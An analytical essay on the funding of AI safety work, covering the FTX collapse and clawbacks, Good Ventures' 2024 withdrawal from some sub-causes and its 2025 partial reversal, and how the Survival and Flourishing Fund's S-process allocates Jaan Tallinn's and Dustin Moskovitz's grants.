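Much of the replacement money for these grantees came from donors who were already important to the field. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy gave ARC $1.25 million for general support, the same amount ARC had set aside for FTX's creditors. That month it also gave the Center for AI Safety $5.16 million, about four-fifths of the sum that the estate later asked about. Neither grant was titled as a replacement for FTX money, and Open Philanthropy might have planned both before the collapse. Still, the grants gave two of FTX's larger AI safety grantees substantial new support almost immediately, while making both more dependent on the field's largest funder.

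Open Philanthropy's lawyers also helped by publishing guidance for charities that might face clawbacks. The guidance was useful to groups that could not afford to work out their position from scratch, but it did not provide money for repayments.

Tallinn and an organisation connected with SFF provided $1.7 million towards Lightcone's settlement, partly as an advance on future gifts. Tallinn would pay only half of what SFF's recommenders proposed for Lightcone until the amount withheld reached $1.29 million. Covering part of the cost of FTX's failure therefore used money that another donor could otherwise have spent on new work.

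Individuals also stepped in. The cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb each gave Lightcone $1 million in 2023, and the blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000. Lightcone later asked its readers for donations, but in the first year two very rich people did more to keep it running than many small donors could have at short notice.

The field found money harder to get in 2023, though FTX was only part of the reason. In a survey of effective altruism funding that year, Ville and Jona estimated that FTX's collapse had cut expected funding across all causes by several hundred million dollars a year. Most of this was money the Future Fund had not yet given. They also relayed McAleese's projection that the main effective altruism funders would spend about 30% less on AI safety in 2023 than in 2022, which is close to the drop that would occur if the Future Fund disappeared and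 the others kept giving the same amount. Ville and Jona thought the projection was too pessimistic about Open Philanthropy, but they still expected some fall.

Demand for funding was growing at the same time. By rough estimates, the number of full-time technical AI safety researchers grew from about 20 at the end of 2016 to 300 in September 2022. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, wrote in July 2023 that grantmakers who used to be short of good projects were now short of money. One new programme, Lightspeed Grants, received about 600 applications. Ville and Jona noted that this did not prove there was a funding gap, because outsiders did not know how many of the rejected proposals deserved support.

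Open Philanthropy's AI teams were short of staff, and by September 2023 only one of its grantmakers, Ajeya Cotra, worked mainly on technical AI safety. Even a donor with enough money to replace a failed funder can't do so quickly if its staff don't know the grantees. The Future Fund had relied on more than a hundred regrantors to find projects, and Open Philanthropy did not gain their knowledge when the fund closed.

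### Would another large donor have been enough?

Moskovitz had taken FTX's arrival as a sign that AI safety and other effective altruism causes would soon have many large donors. In a 2024 discussion of an Open Philanthropy announcement, he recalled that "it felt like plurality was happening". One participant replied that it had been a mistake to think FTX and Open Philanthropy were enough. Moskovitz said he had never thought two were enough, but had seen FTX as a source of "momentum" that would lead more donors to follow. He no longer felt that more would.

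A simple model helps to show what a second or third donor can do. Suppose each donor's giving varies from year to year by the same proportion, v. (Technically, v is the standard deviation divided by the average.) If the donors' decisions are independent, then the variability of the total, V, depends on the concentration index H:

V = v × √H

This follows because the variances of independent donations add. A donor with a share s of the money contributes (v × s)² to the variance of the total, measured as a fraction of the average total squared. These contributions add up to v²H, where H is the sum of the squared shares, and V is the square root of that. With four equal donors, the total varies half as much as it would with one, because one donor's good year will sometimes offset another's bad one.

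Donors' fortunes may rise and fall together, however. If every pair of donors has the same correlation r, which is 0 for independent donors and 1 for donors who always move together, the formula becomes:

V = v × √(r + (1 − r)H)

The extra term comes from pairs of donors. The shares add up to 1, so the square of their sum is also 1. The squares of the individual shares add up to H, and the products of different donors' shares make up the remaining 1 − H. Correlation adds r times that remainder, so H becomes H + r(1 − H), or r + (1 − r)H.

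The index was 0.54 in 2025. It would have fallen to 0.38 if a new donor had added $150 million to that year's $566 million. The table shows how this change would affect the total if each donor's giving typically varied by 30% a year.

| | Independent donors (r = 0) | Partly linked donors (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new donor, H = 0.54 | 22.0% | 26.3% |
| After the new donor, H = 0.38 | 18.5% | 24.9% |

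The new donor reduces variability by about 16% if donors are independent, but by only 5% if the correlation between them is 0.5. At that correlation, the total would still vary by about 21% even if thousands of tiny donors replaced all the large ones and H fell almost to zero. A handful of independent donors with an H of 0.38 would provide steadier funding.

The new donor's reliability also matters. The calculation assumes that every donor's giving varies by the same proportion, which would have been a poor assumption about a young cryptocurrency business. In the example with independent donors, a newcomer whose giving varied more than about twice as much as everyone else's would make the total more variable in percentage terms. Grantees would still have more money on average, but they might hire people or buy buildings as if the extra money were permanent.

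We can't infer from FTX's failure how strongly donors' giving is correlated. Some of the same conditions affected donors with technology fortunes in 2022, when shares in Facebook's parent company fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy raised the value per dollar it required of proposals that year, but it still planned to increase its total giving from $650 million in 2022 to $700 million in 2023. A donor with a large fortune can keep giving through a bad year in the stock market, so donors' grants are probably less correlated than their wealth. Donors may also withdraw for the same non-financial reason, such as a scandal that makes the cause less attractive. New donors whose wealth comes from AI companies would share a more specific financial risk, a fall in the value of those companies.

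The formula is better suited to ordinary ups and downs in funding than to the loss of a donor. If Coefficient had stopped all its grants in 2025, the other funders in Manifund's table would have provided $157 million. A new donor giving $150 million would have nearly doubled that amount. So a donor who makes little difference to the field's stability in normal years could still determine how much of the field survives the loss of its largest funder.

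Clawbacks also add to the risk. In the formula, a donor's giving can fall no lower than zero, but the FTX estate took back money from earlier years. A grantee with many donors can still have to return a tainted grant. ARC could deal with this because most of its grant was still in the bank. Lightcone had three large funding sources but was still in serious trouble because it had already spent the money.

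### The case for having few donors

Hung and Hager (2019), in a meta-analysis of studies of nonprofit finances, found a small positive association between revenue diversification and financial health, which suggests that varied income helps a little. But the causation is hard to establish, since healthy charities may find it easier to attract new sources of income. Such studies also tend to measure the mix of income types, such as donations, fees and investment returns. An AI safety group that lives on grants from five foundations would look undiversified by that measure, even though losing one of them might not threaten it.

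Concentrating on one type of funder may help an organisation grow. *How Nonprofits Get Really Big* (Foster and Fine, 2007) examined the 144 American nonprofits founded since 1970 that had reached $50 million in annual revenue. Most had raised the bulk of their money from a single type of funder, such as government or corporations, and had organised themselves around that funder's needs. But one type of funder can include many separate agencies or companies. Because the study covered only organisations that had succeeded, it cannot show how many others followed the same strategy and failed when the money stopped.

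Their explanation fits AI safety fairly well. Every additional funder has its own forms, deadlines and interests, and someone at the grantee has to deal with them instead of doing research. A single large funder that already understands the work can decide quickly and commit money for several years, which lets a group offer researchers stable jobs. Coefficient's three-year grant to FAR.AI is an example. A group that had to raise the same budget from ten donors would probably spend more of its leaders' time on fundraising and might not know until late in the year whether it could keep all its staff.

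Few funders can also mean better coordination. In the 2024 discussion, another commenter argued that FTX had rapidly funded projects that looked bad and were bad, which had indirectly harmed the reputation of Open Philanthropy and effective altruism. More independent funders make such projects harder for any one funder to stop, because an applicant who is turned down can go to the next. Moskovitz agreed that spreading projects among funders reduced only some of the risks, some of the time. He still wanted more donors, partly because a dominant funder also had to put energy, attention and political influence into the causes it supported, and he thought these were scarcer than capital.

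## What happened when Good Ventures stopped funding some areas in 2024?

In June 2024 Good Ventures, the field's largest donor, announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It was not closing any whole programme, and it generally expected to keep increasing its grants in existing areas through Open Philanthropy. By default, it would not expand into new causes in the near term.

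At Good Ventures' 2023 level of giving, 5% would be about $29 million a year, spread over every cause from AI to farm animals. The foundation had already notified the grantees that would lose funding. It said that the decision did not reflect the value of their work, that it was very likely leaving good opportunities unfunded, and that Good Ventures had made the decision, not Open Philanthropy's staff. The donors' right to refuse their adviser's recommendations had seldom mattered in public, but it now determined which fields the adviser could support.

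The withdrawal had begun earlier for at least one grantee, Lightcone Infrastructure. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) describes a grant of $2.96 million over two years. Most of this was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, but $370,000 was an "exit grant" for all of Lightcone's other work. Lightcone reported that by late 2024 Good Ventures would not accept any further recommendation to fund it.

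### Which AI work lost support?

Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas it was leaving. Moskovitz, Berger and other Open Philanthropy staff confirmed some of them in online discussions. Muehlhauser did so as lukeprog (2024) in *lukeprog's Quick takes*. Todd (2025) gives the fullest list for AI in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, first posted in December 2024. He had just helped recommend SFF's grants, and he described the categories as his own rather than the funder's.

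| Area | Confirmed by the funder or its adviser | Reported by grantees and observers |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds: whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally | Berger named it as a possible new area that Good Ventures did not plan to fund | Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, believed it had lost significant funding for this work |
| The rationalist community, a network centred on LessWrong that tries to improve human reasoning | Moskovitz wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for it | Todd listed LessWrong, Lightcone, MIRI and two training programmes, CFAR and SPARC |
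| Right-of-centre AI policy | Muehlhauser confirmed limits on "some kinds" of advocacy | Todd listed many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation |
| Problems that would remain if AI did what its makers intended, such as regulating explosive growth | None in the announcement | Todd listed it |
| Outreach to high-school students | None in the announcement | Todd listed it, with the organisation Non-Trivial as his example |

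Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore digital minds, so Good Ventures was mostly declining to enter that area rather than leaving it. Todd also gave a longer list of work that Good Ventures was not funding, or not fully funding, for reasons unrelated to the announcement. Many think tanks outside the United States did not want to seem influenced by an American organisation. Foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns. Some groups, including most of those doing highly theoretical research on AI agents, had failed to persuade Open Philanthropy that they were worth the money.

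People argued most about the right-of-centre groups. Habryka had written that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund policy work that was even slightly right of centre, which he had inferred from things he had heard. Muehlhauser replied that the real limits were much narrower and not sharply defined, and that they might change. He added that Good Ventures funded plenty of work with Republicans. Muehlhauser's original post had not mentioned any limits, and he confirmed them only after a commenter noticed that he had described recommending right-of-centre projects to "several funders" without saying that Good Ventures was one of them. When another reader asked which kinds of advocacy he meant, he did not reply in the thread.

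Moskovitz said openly that there was no list because he expected people in effective altruism to dispute every boundary he drew. He chose to be less clear, and as a result other donors could not tell which gaps had opened. The commenter who questioned Muehlhauser argued that a funder this important to a field should state its preferences, so that someone who cared about an excluded niche could, for example, take a well-paid job and fund it instead of working in it. He did not object to a donor having preferences.

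### The costs Moskovitz described

Good Ventures said it had expanded too quickly. Each new cause took up its leaders' time, and they wanted a smaller set of strategies that they had the energy for and felt "more bought in" to.

Moskovitz gave more detail in the discussion below the announcement. He wrote that he spent some of his energy on nearly every cause and found this harder when he lacked conviction. Political work at the national level made him anxious about retribution, but he believed in it enough to continue. Insect welfare cost little, but he had thought about it for a long time without becoming convinced that it deserved money ahead of chickens, cows or pigs. Small areas like it also kept multiplying. He had deferred to his advisers "for a really long time, until it became too much".

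He also felt responsible for what grantees did later. In 2019 Good Ventures made a grant to a group that went on to support Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin. People in the city still knew him as a Boudin supporter, and a public correction helped only a little. He once proposed endowing a separate grantmaker that would make its own choices. His team told him it was naive to think critics would then stop blaming him, and he came to agree.

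Moskovitz objected to the rationalist community partly because of its habits of debate. Rationalists favour "decoupling", which means judging an idea apart from its associations and from the other opinions of the person who holds it. He thought this drew in people with fringe views, and he did not want to end up paying for a platform for somebody he loathed. At first he tried to remove the troublesome grants one at a time, but he could not predict from a proposal which ones would cause trouble. He also did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave the decisions to its staff. He settled on broad exclusions and accepted that some valuable projects would miss out on funding.

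Habryka thought "limited capacity" was a euphemism. His best guess was that Moskovitz and Tuna did not value the excluded work and that Open Philanthropy had no time to change their minds. He also thought they wanted to avoid the harm to their reputation and other problems that came from supporting things that looked weird. Moskovitz answered that he considered all the areas valuable in expectation. At first he called the point about reputation and weirdness basically right, but withdrew this when readers took him to mean only bad publicity.

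The critics had a point, since shortage of time cannot explain the pattern by itself. One commenter asked why research on digital minds should take more of a donor's attention than technical AI safety, a far larger programme. The Boudin story is plainly about reputation and the insect example about disagreement, but Moskovitz gave both examples himself, so he was not hiding these motives. Fear of bad press alone also fits the facts poorly, because, as another commenter observed, most of the past year's hostile coverage of effective altruism had concerned work that Good Ventures would keep funding, above all AI risk. Moskovitz seems to have been willing to accept a limited amount of trouble, and only for the causes he believed in most.

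### Effects on the adviser's staff

The decision left Open Philanthropy's staff unable to recommend to Good Ventures some of the projects they rated highly. Habryka predicted that most staff would say they could no longer make a non-trivial part of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" but thought that whether the change was "huge" was a matter of judgement.

Habryka expected the exclusions to discourage people well beyond the groups that lost money. He described one way this could happen in the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, which Elizabeth Van Nostrand co-hosted. He claimed that a project's risk to Moskovitz's reputation had to be obviously low, not just low, because Open Philanthropy's employees had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. If Habryka was right, the staff would have turned away more projects than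 the donors wanted them to. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided.

Moskovitz accepted part of this. He told Habryka that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", said he had not intended it, and promised to try to reduce it. His admission adds little evidence about the size of the effect, because he did not work in Open Philanthropy's office and was relying on Habryka's reading of how the staff felt. He also pointed out that nobody had lost a job over the change and that many employees still agreed with Habryka rather than with him.

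Berger apologised to the affected grantees for the unpleasant surprise and for failing to anticipate it. He called heavy reliance on one funder "a structural risk", especially in work on global catastrophic risks. He thought more donors would make the field's income steadier and reduce the time and energy Good Ventures spent as the dominant funder. Until then, Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for any grant likely to draw on the couple's limited attention. It also brought forward its plans to advise other philanthropists.

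### How 5% of a budget can be most of a field

A cut that is small for a large donor can remove most of a small field's income. Suppose a donor gives away $600 million a year, including $8 million to a subfield with a total income of $10 million. If the donor leaves the subfield, it redirects only 1.3% of its giving, but the subfield loses 80% of its income. The other donors, who gave $2 million between them, would have to give five times as much to restore the total.

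More generally, if the departing donor supplied a share d of the subfield's money, the remaining donors must multiply their giving by:

1 / (1 − d)

The multiple is 1.25 if the donor supplied 20% of the money, 2 if it supplied half, and 10 if it supplied 90%. It does not depend on the size of the donor's own budget, so grantees could learn very little about their prospects from the "less than 5%" figure.

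Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone came to $2.96 million over two years, or about $1.5 million a year. That was roughly a quarter of 1% of what Good Ventures gave through Open Philanthropy in 2023, but about half of the $3 million a year that Lightcone was spending by 2024.

The percentage also leaves out areas that Good Ventures had never funded, no matter how much Open Philanthropy's staff had hoped to spend there. And the exclusions could apply to whole organisations. Lightcone understood that Good Ventures would refuse to fund a project involved in almost any "rationality community building", even if that was a fraction of its work and there was a strong case for the rest. If Lightcone was right, a group could lose support for AI safety research of a kind that Good Ventures still wanted to fund.

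### How much harder was it to raise money?

Todd guessed that many of the groups on his lists recently had access to only about 25% of the available philanthropic capital. This roughly matches the known grant totals for 2024, when funders other than Open Philanthropy supplied about 31% of the money. Some of those funders presumably avoided the same areas as Good Ventures.

He also estimated that in SFF's 2024 round, these groups faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as groups eligible for Good Ventures funding. The funding bar is the expected value per dollar that a proposal must reach to get money. If an eligible project needed to produce 10 units of benefit per $1,000, an excluded project would have needed 15 to 30. A project offering 12 would have been funded only if it was eligible for Good Ventures funding.

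To estimate the effect in money, suppose each doubling of spending in an area adds the same benefit. The value of the next dollar is then inversely proportional to what the area already receives, so an area facing a bar twice as high has half the money it would have under equal treatment. Todd's range would imply that the excluded groups were getting between a third and two-thirds of what they would otherwise have had. They could lose access to three-quarters of the capital without losing three-quarters of their income, because other donors could shift money towards the gaps. SFF did some of this, giving out over $19 million after initially targeting $5–15 million, though Todd said it still could not fill all the gaps.

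His estimates deserve some caution. He had seen the proposals and the competition for money first-hand, but he published no calculation and was writing to persuade donors that there were good opportunities. The estimates also cover both of his lists, including foreign think tanks and groups that Open Philanthropy had judged on their merits and turned down, so they do not isolate the effect of the 2024 exits.

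At least one reader reported acting on the argument, selling $200,000 more of their OpenAI shares than they otherwise would have so they could donate the money quickly.

### Lightcone and other affected groups

By late 2024, Lightcone Infrastructure had about $200,000 in the bank and needed about $3 million for the next twelve months. Habryka very roughly estimated that two-thirds of its funding sources since 2022 had dropped out and that another sixth would go towards the settlement with FTX's creditors. Good Ventures caused only part of the shortfall, since FTX was also among the lost sources. SFF remained, but around half of its recommenders typically had to recuse themselves from decisions about Lightcone because they were friends with its staff.

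Some evidence suggests that Lightcone lost the money for reasons other than a low opinion of its work at Open Philanthropy. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked people doing good work in its priority areas what had helped them get there. It weighted the answers by each person's expected impact and compared the results with each programme's cost. SPARC was the cheapest, at $9 per point of impact, followed by LessWrong at $46 and the careers charity 80,000 Hours at $88. Four years later, SPARC and LessWrong were both on Todd's list of exclusions, as was CFAR, the most expensive of the five programmes in the table at $273. The survey was only one of the things Open Philanthropy considered, and Lightcone published these figures in an appeal for donations.

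The appeal succeeded. Lightcone spent $3.1 million more than it earned in 2025, almost exactly what donors had given it over the past year. This included $1 million of interest on its campus, deferred from 2024. Without that payment, it expected to need about $2 million to continue the same operations in 2026. At one point, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 raised toward a $2 million goal.

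But Lightcone stopped developing Lightspeed Grants, which was meant partly to let donors other than Tallinn give money away through it. Habryka said he stopped largely because Open Philanthropy had ended its support for Lightcone's work outside LessWrong. The largest funder's withdrawal therefore held back a project meant to reduce the field's dependence on large funders. Moskovitz told Habryka that he regretted the lost time and accepted much of the responsibility.

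Rethink Priorities found replacement funding for only some of its work. Much of its recent work had been on farmed invertebrates and wild animals, two areas outside AI that Good Ventures left. Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund agreed to sustain its insect research through 2026, but other invertebrate and wild-animal projects had no secure funding. For its work on digital minds, Rethink Priorities had raised some replacement money but had no long-term commitments. It called its estimate of the loss there speculative and did not give a dollar figure. Non-Trivial, the high-school programme, was $1 million short when Todd wrote.

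The effect on right-of-centre AI policy work is harder to determine. Muehlhauser said that money was not the obstacle, because other donors had millions of dollars available for such work, perhaps tens of millions, and his team had found only a few proposals that seemed good enough after years of searching. He added that Open Philanthropy had helped move tens of millions of dollars over the previous year from other funders to groups working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had just stopped funding. Habryka did not believe that good proposals were so scarce, and thought Muehlhauser's team rarely met the people who could do the work. He also argued that founders had a strong incentive to avoid the political right if the main funder might reject them.

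Both accounts could be true. If conservative founders expected a refusal and never applied, Muehlhauser would see a shortage of applicants and unspent money, as he described. A count of rejected grants would not include these founders. Finding out how many there were would require evidence from people who considered starting such groups, including those who gave up.

### The partial reversal of October 2025

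On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures had relaxed some of the limits. The foundation was now open to funding work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a couple of smaller areas, such as macrostrategy (the study of what matters most for humanity's long-term future). For the time being it would decide on these case by case.

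Open Philanthropy did not set a budget for the newly permitted work or name any grants. It had not yet decided where digital minds would fit among its programmes or whether to invite applications. It also played down the change, saying that it was working with more donors and could already direct money to promising projects that did not suit Good Ventures. This explanation was more credible than it would have been a year earlier. In November 2024 Habryka had estimated that Good Ventures provided at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and he expected that share to hold, but in 2025 about a fifth of the money came from other donors.

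The update did not mention the rationalist community, and Lightcone kept asking the public to fund its 2026 budget. Moskovitz is now paying for almost half of SFF's main 2026 round. SFF continued to support Lightcone after Good Ventures stopped, but his contribution alone does not show whether any of his share is going to the groups his foundation had excluded.

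## Does Jaan Tallinn's money provide an independent second judgement?

A group that Good Ventures rejects can still apply to SFF, most of whose money has come from Jaan Tallinn. The value of this second chance depends on whether SFF makes the same mistakes as the first funder. Suppose each funder wrongly rejects a share p of good proposals, and the correlation between their mistakes is r. The share of good proposals that both reject is:

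p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two funders each wrongly reject 30% of good proposals and their mistakes are unrelated, both will reject 9% of good proposals. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, both will reject 19.5%. If they always make the same mistakes, both will reject the same 30%, and the second funder will support none of the good proposals the first turned down. The real correlation is unknown, but SFF's method and its published grants give some idea of how differently it judges.

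### Tallinn's money and priorities

Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype and the file-sharing service Kazaa, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn*. He now invests his own money in young companies. His earlier investments include DeepMind, the AI company that Google later bought, and he was also one of its directors. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, wrote that Tallinn was much less well known than Elon Musk but had arguably done more than any other technology investor to address the threat from AI.

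In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn made a concrete commitment about his giving from 2020 to 2024, and he published an overview for each of those years. The commitment did not cover 2025 or 2026, when SFF held its two largest rounds.

He also publishes his priorities for applicants and evaluators, including restrictions on AI development. Some of his grants follow this priority closely. In 2026 he is giving about $1 million to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. In 2024 he paid about two-thirds of a $4.1 million round for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", mechanisms in AI chips that could enforce limits on how people use the chips.

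### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes most of its recommendations through the S-process, short for "Simulation Process". *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that each member of a panel of recommenders estimates the value of giving an applicant another dollar, and how that value falls as the applicant receives more. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their estimates. Tallinn similarly estimates the value of letting each recommender direct another dollar. Software combines the two sets of estimates into proposed grants, which Tallinn can adjust before they become final.

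In a simplified example of how the two sets of estimates interact, a funder has $500,000, two recommenders called Ana and Ben, and three applicants: a laboratory, a training course and a campaign. The software gives out $100,000 at a time.

| Estimated value of | First $100,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting Ana choose (funder's estimate) | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Letting Ben choose (funder's estimate) | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
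| Funding the laboratory (Ana) | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Funding the course (Ana) | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Funding the campaign (Ana) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Funding the laboratory (Ben) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Funding the course (Ben) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Funding the campaign (Ben) | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The funder's five highest values are 10, 9, 8, 6 and 5, so the turns go to Ana, Ben, Ana, Ana and Ben. Ana gives $100,000 to the laboratory, and Ben gives $100,000 to the campaign. On her next turn, Ana gives $100,000 to the course, because she values its first $100,000 at 7 and the laboratory's second at 6. She then gives the laboratory its second $100,000, and Ben gives the campaign another $100,000. The laboratory and the campaign end up with $200,000 each and the course with $100,000.

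If the funder had averaged the recommenders' estimates instead, the course would have received $200,000 and the campaign $100,000. If both recommenders had needed to approve each grant, the campaign would have received nothing, because Ana saw no value in it. The S-process deliberately favours proposals that excite at least one recommender over those that everyone finds acceptable, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process Recommendations* (2021). In that round, recommenders could also publicly disown grants they thought were mistakes.

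SFF has since added a simulated "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which uses the equally weighted average of the real recommenders' estimates. It directed $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025, including $676,000 of FAR.AI's $919,000. It seems that many recommenders liked FAR.AI but few ranked it first.

The estimates also show what SFF would do with more money. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), SFF simulated larger budgets and published the results for other donors. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, would have received $780,000 of the first extra $5 million and $170,000 of the next $10 million. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, would have received $220,000 and then $990,000. A donor with a small amount to give could use these results to find the gaps that SFF's recommenders considered most urgent.

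### Speculation grants, tracks and matching pledges

A full S-process round takes six to eight months, which is a long wait for a small group. SFF therefore also has "speculators", people chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser who can approve smaller grants from their own budgets at any time. Most recipients get this money within a month of approval. In 2025, speculators paid out $6.15 million that recommenders later endorsed and $0.59 million that they did not.

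Speculators also act as gatekeepers, because only a speculation grant guarantees that recommenders will consider an application. Recommenders can add other applications themselves but rarely do. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant, so an applicant whom no speculator chooses to fund has little chance of reaching the recommenders.

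SFF divides the panel for its main round into three tracks. In 2025, six recommenders served on the Main Track. Three served on the Freedom Track, looking for ways to stop AI from concentrating authority, and three on the Fairness Track, looking for ways AI could help disadvantaged people. Recommenders could fund work outside their track's focus. Those on the Freedom Track directed $13.99 million, although applications aimed at freedom but not fairness received only $1.11 million.

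SFF introduced matching pledges in 2025, partly to bring more donors into the field. Tallinn promises to match outside donations to a grantee at a fixed rate, up to a limit. To collect a full $300,000 pledge, a grantee must raise $100,000 elsewhere if Tallinn gives three dollars for every outside dollar, or $600,000 if he gives fifty cents. The algorithm gave a boost to applicants who accepted this condition, taking account of the outside money they would have to raise. Pledges made up $9.7 million, or 28%, of the 2025 recommendations. All of MIRI's $1.6 million was a matching pledge, so MIRI could receive it only by raising money from others. A pledge diversifies a grantee's funding less if the donation that unlocks it comes from a funder the grantee already depends on.

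### How much SFF gives

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has grown quickly since 2019. Most amounts in the table come from its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and the rest come from its 2025 announcement and its list of individual grants. All amounts are in millions of dollars and cover every cause, not only AI.

| Year | Total | Planned for the rounds | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
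| 2019 | 2.9 | 1–2 (fourth quarter only) | Two rounds |
| 2020 | 5.4 | 3.3–4.5 | Two rounds |
| 2021 | 19.4 | 17–22 | Two rounds |
| 2022 | 18.1 | 13–18 | Two rounds |
| 2023 | 42.3 | 19–31 | Two rounds, including 9.6 through Lightspeed Grants |
| 2024 | 40.6 | 6–19 | Main round 19.9, chip round 4.1, other grants 16.6 |
| 2025 | 34.9 | 10–20 | One round, including unclaimed matching pledges |
| 2026 | 63.1 | 14–28 | Main round only, including matching pledges |

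The planned amounts are evidently not hard limits. In the main 2024 round, recommenders endorsed $19.01 million, although the planned maximum was $15 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The figure for 2026 does not yet include three smaller rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

These totals include grants that recommenders did not choose. In 2024, SFF's Initiative Committee, which gives grants without inviting applications, distributed about $16.6 million, or 41% of the year's money. Its largest grant was $4 million to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Tallinn can also make grants alone, as he did to MIT in 2023. His giving therefore depends less on the recommenders' judgement than it would if all of it went through the S-process.

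### Where SFF's choices differ from Good Ventures'

SFF continued to support some of the groups affected by Good Ventures' exits. The next table shows its support for five organisations that Todd listed as excluded. The amounts include matching pledges, and the 2026 figures are based on the assumption that SFF lists amounts in the same order as the donors' names.

| Grantee | SFF 2024 | SFF 2025 | Tallinn 2026 | Moskovitz 2026 |
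|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $2,434,000 | $1,311,000 | $671,000 | $3,011,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $518,000 | $777,000 | $254,000 | $785,000 |
| MIRI | $54,000 | $1,607,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-Trivial | 0 | 0 | $221,000 | $94,000 |
| CFAR | 0 | 0 | $5,000 | 0 |

Most of Lightcone's 2024 money was a $1.72 million grant that appears to have been help with its FTX settlement, which left much less for its ordinary work. CFAR, which teaches reasoning skills, has received almost nothing in its own name since the exits, and Non-Trivial had to wait until 2026 for a grant. SFF clearly did not apply Good Ventures' exclusions, but some of the excluded groups still failed to persuade its recommenders.

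At least ten organisations have also received money from both funders at some point: ARC, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, Redwood Research, Epoch AI, MIRI, Lightcone, FLI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which trains students. The full number is probably much higher, but it is hard to count because many small groups receive grants through another charity, and the same group can appear under more than one name.

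SFF usually gives less than Coefficient to the larger technical organisations on this list. It gave Redwood about $2.4 million in 2022 and 2023, while Coefficient's grant in November 2025 was $36 million, fifteen times as much. If Coefficient stopped funding Redwood, a favourable judgement from SFF would not make up the shortfall. SFF can be the larger funder for a small group. Open Philanthropy recommended $42,807 to the Cambridge initiative for a cybersecurity course, while SFF's 2026 round includes $496,000 for the initiative's general work.

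Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure* records that in September 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $4.5 million for Lightcone over two years. SFF funded Lightcone before, during and after that period, so it was a real second source when Open Philanthropy withdrew, although it did not replace all the lost funding.

### Lightspeed Grants and the charge against Open Philanthropy

Lightcone created Lightspeed Grants partly so that donors other than Tallinn could use the S-process. The 2023 announcement *Launching Lightspeed Grants* offered quick "venture grants" to applicants who could not wait for the full round. SFF's speculators could make these grants from their existing budgets.

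The round produced $9.62 million in grants, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund included in its own total for late 2023 at Tallinn's request. Lightspeed paid five evaluators $20,000 each, which together came to about 1% of the money distributed. Habryka thought that running the round had also taken about eight months of Lightcone staff time, much of it his own. This was a larger burden than the evaluators' pay, as the staff had another organisation to run.

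Habryka has accused Open Philanthropy of discouraging the Lightspeed project. If he is right, the field's largest grantmaker helped keep decisions centralised when other donors might have adopted a different method. One reply was that Tallinn was Lightspeed's natural funder, because he already used the S-process and a successful platform would have let others share his burden.

This is a reasonable argument about who should have paid the running costs, but it doesn't fully answer the charge. Lightspeed was meant to serve donors who did not want to follow Tallinn, and they might have trusted it less if he had been its only sponsor. Open Philanthropy also had its own interest in bringing more donors into the field. But a platform that relied on Open Philanthropy for its running costs would have been an odd way to reduce dependence on Open Philanthropy.

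The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of intent. Habryka stopped largely because of the lost support, but he also said that distributing millions of dollars did not combine well with being sued by FTX's estate, so Lightspeed might have paused anyway.

### Moskovitz joins Tallinn's list

Other donors had given through SFF before Moskovitz, though on a small scale. Jed McCaleb gave about $1 million in 2020 and 2021. FLI, which Tallinn co-founded, contributed about $1.5 million in late 2023 and $1 million to the chip round. Until 2026, Tallinn supplied nearly all the rest.

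SFF lists both Tallinn and Moskovitz as sources for 70 of the 115 grants in its main 2026 round, and only Tallinn for the other 45. Tallinn's $34.1 million consists of about $25.1 million in ordinary grants and $9.0 million in matching pledges. Moskovitz is giving $29.0 million, or 46% of the total. SFF's list does not describe his role, so it is unclear whether he weighted the recommenders himself, accepted Tallinn's weights or picked from the recommenders' suggestions.

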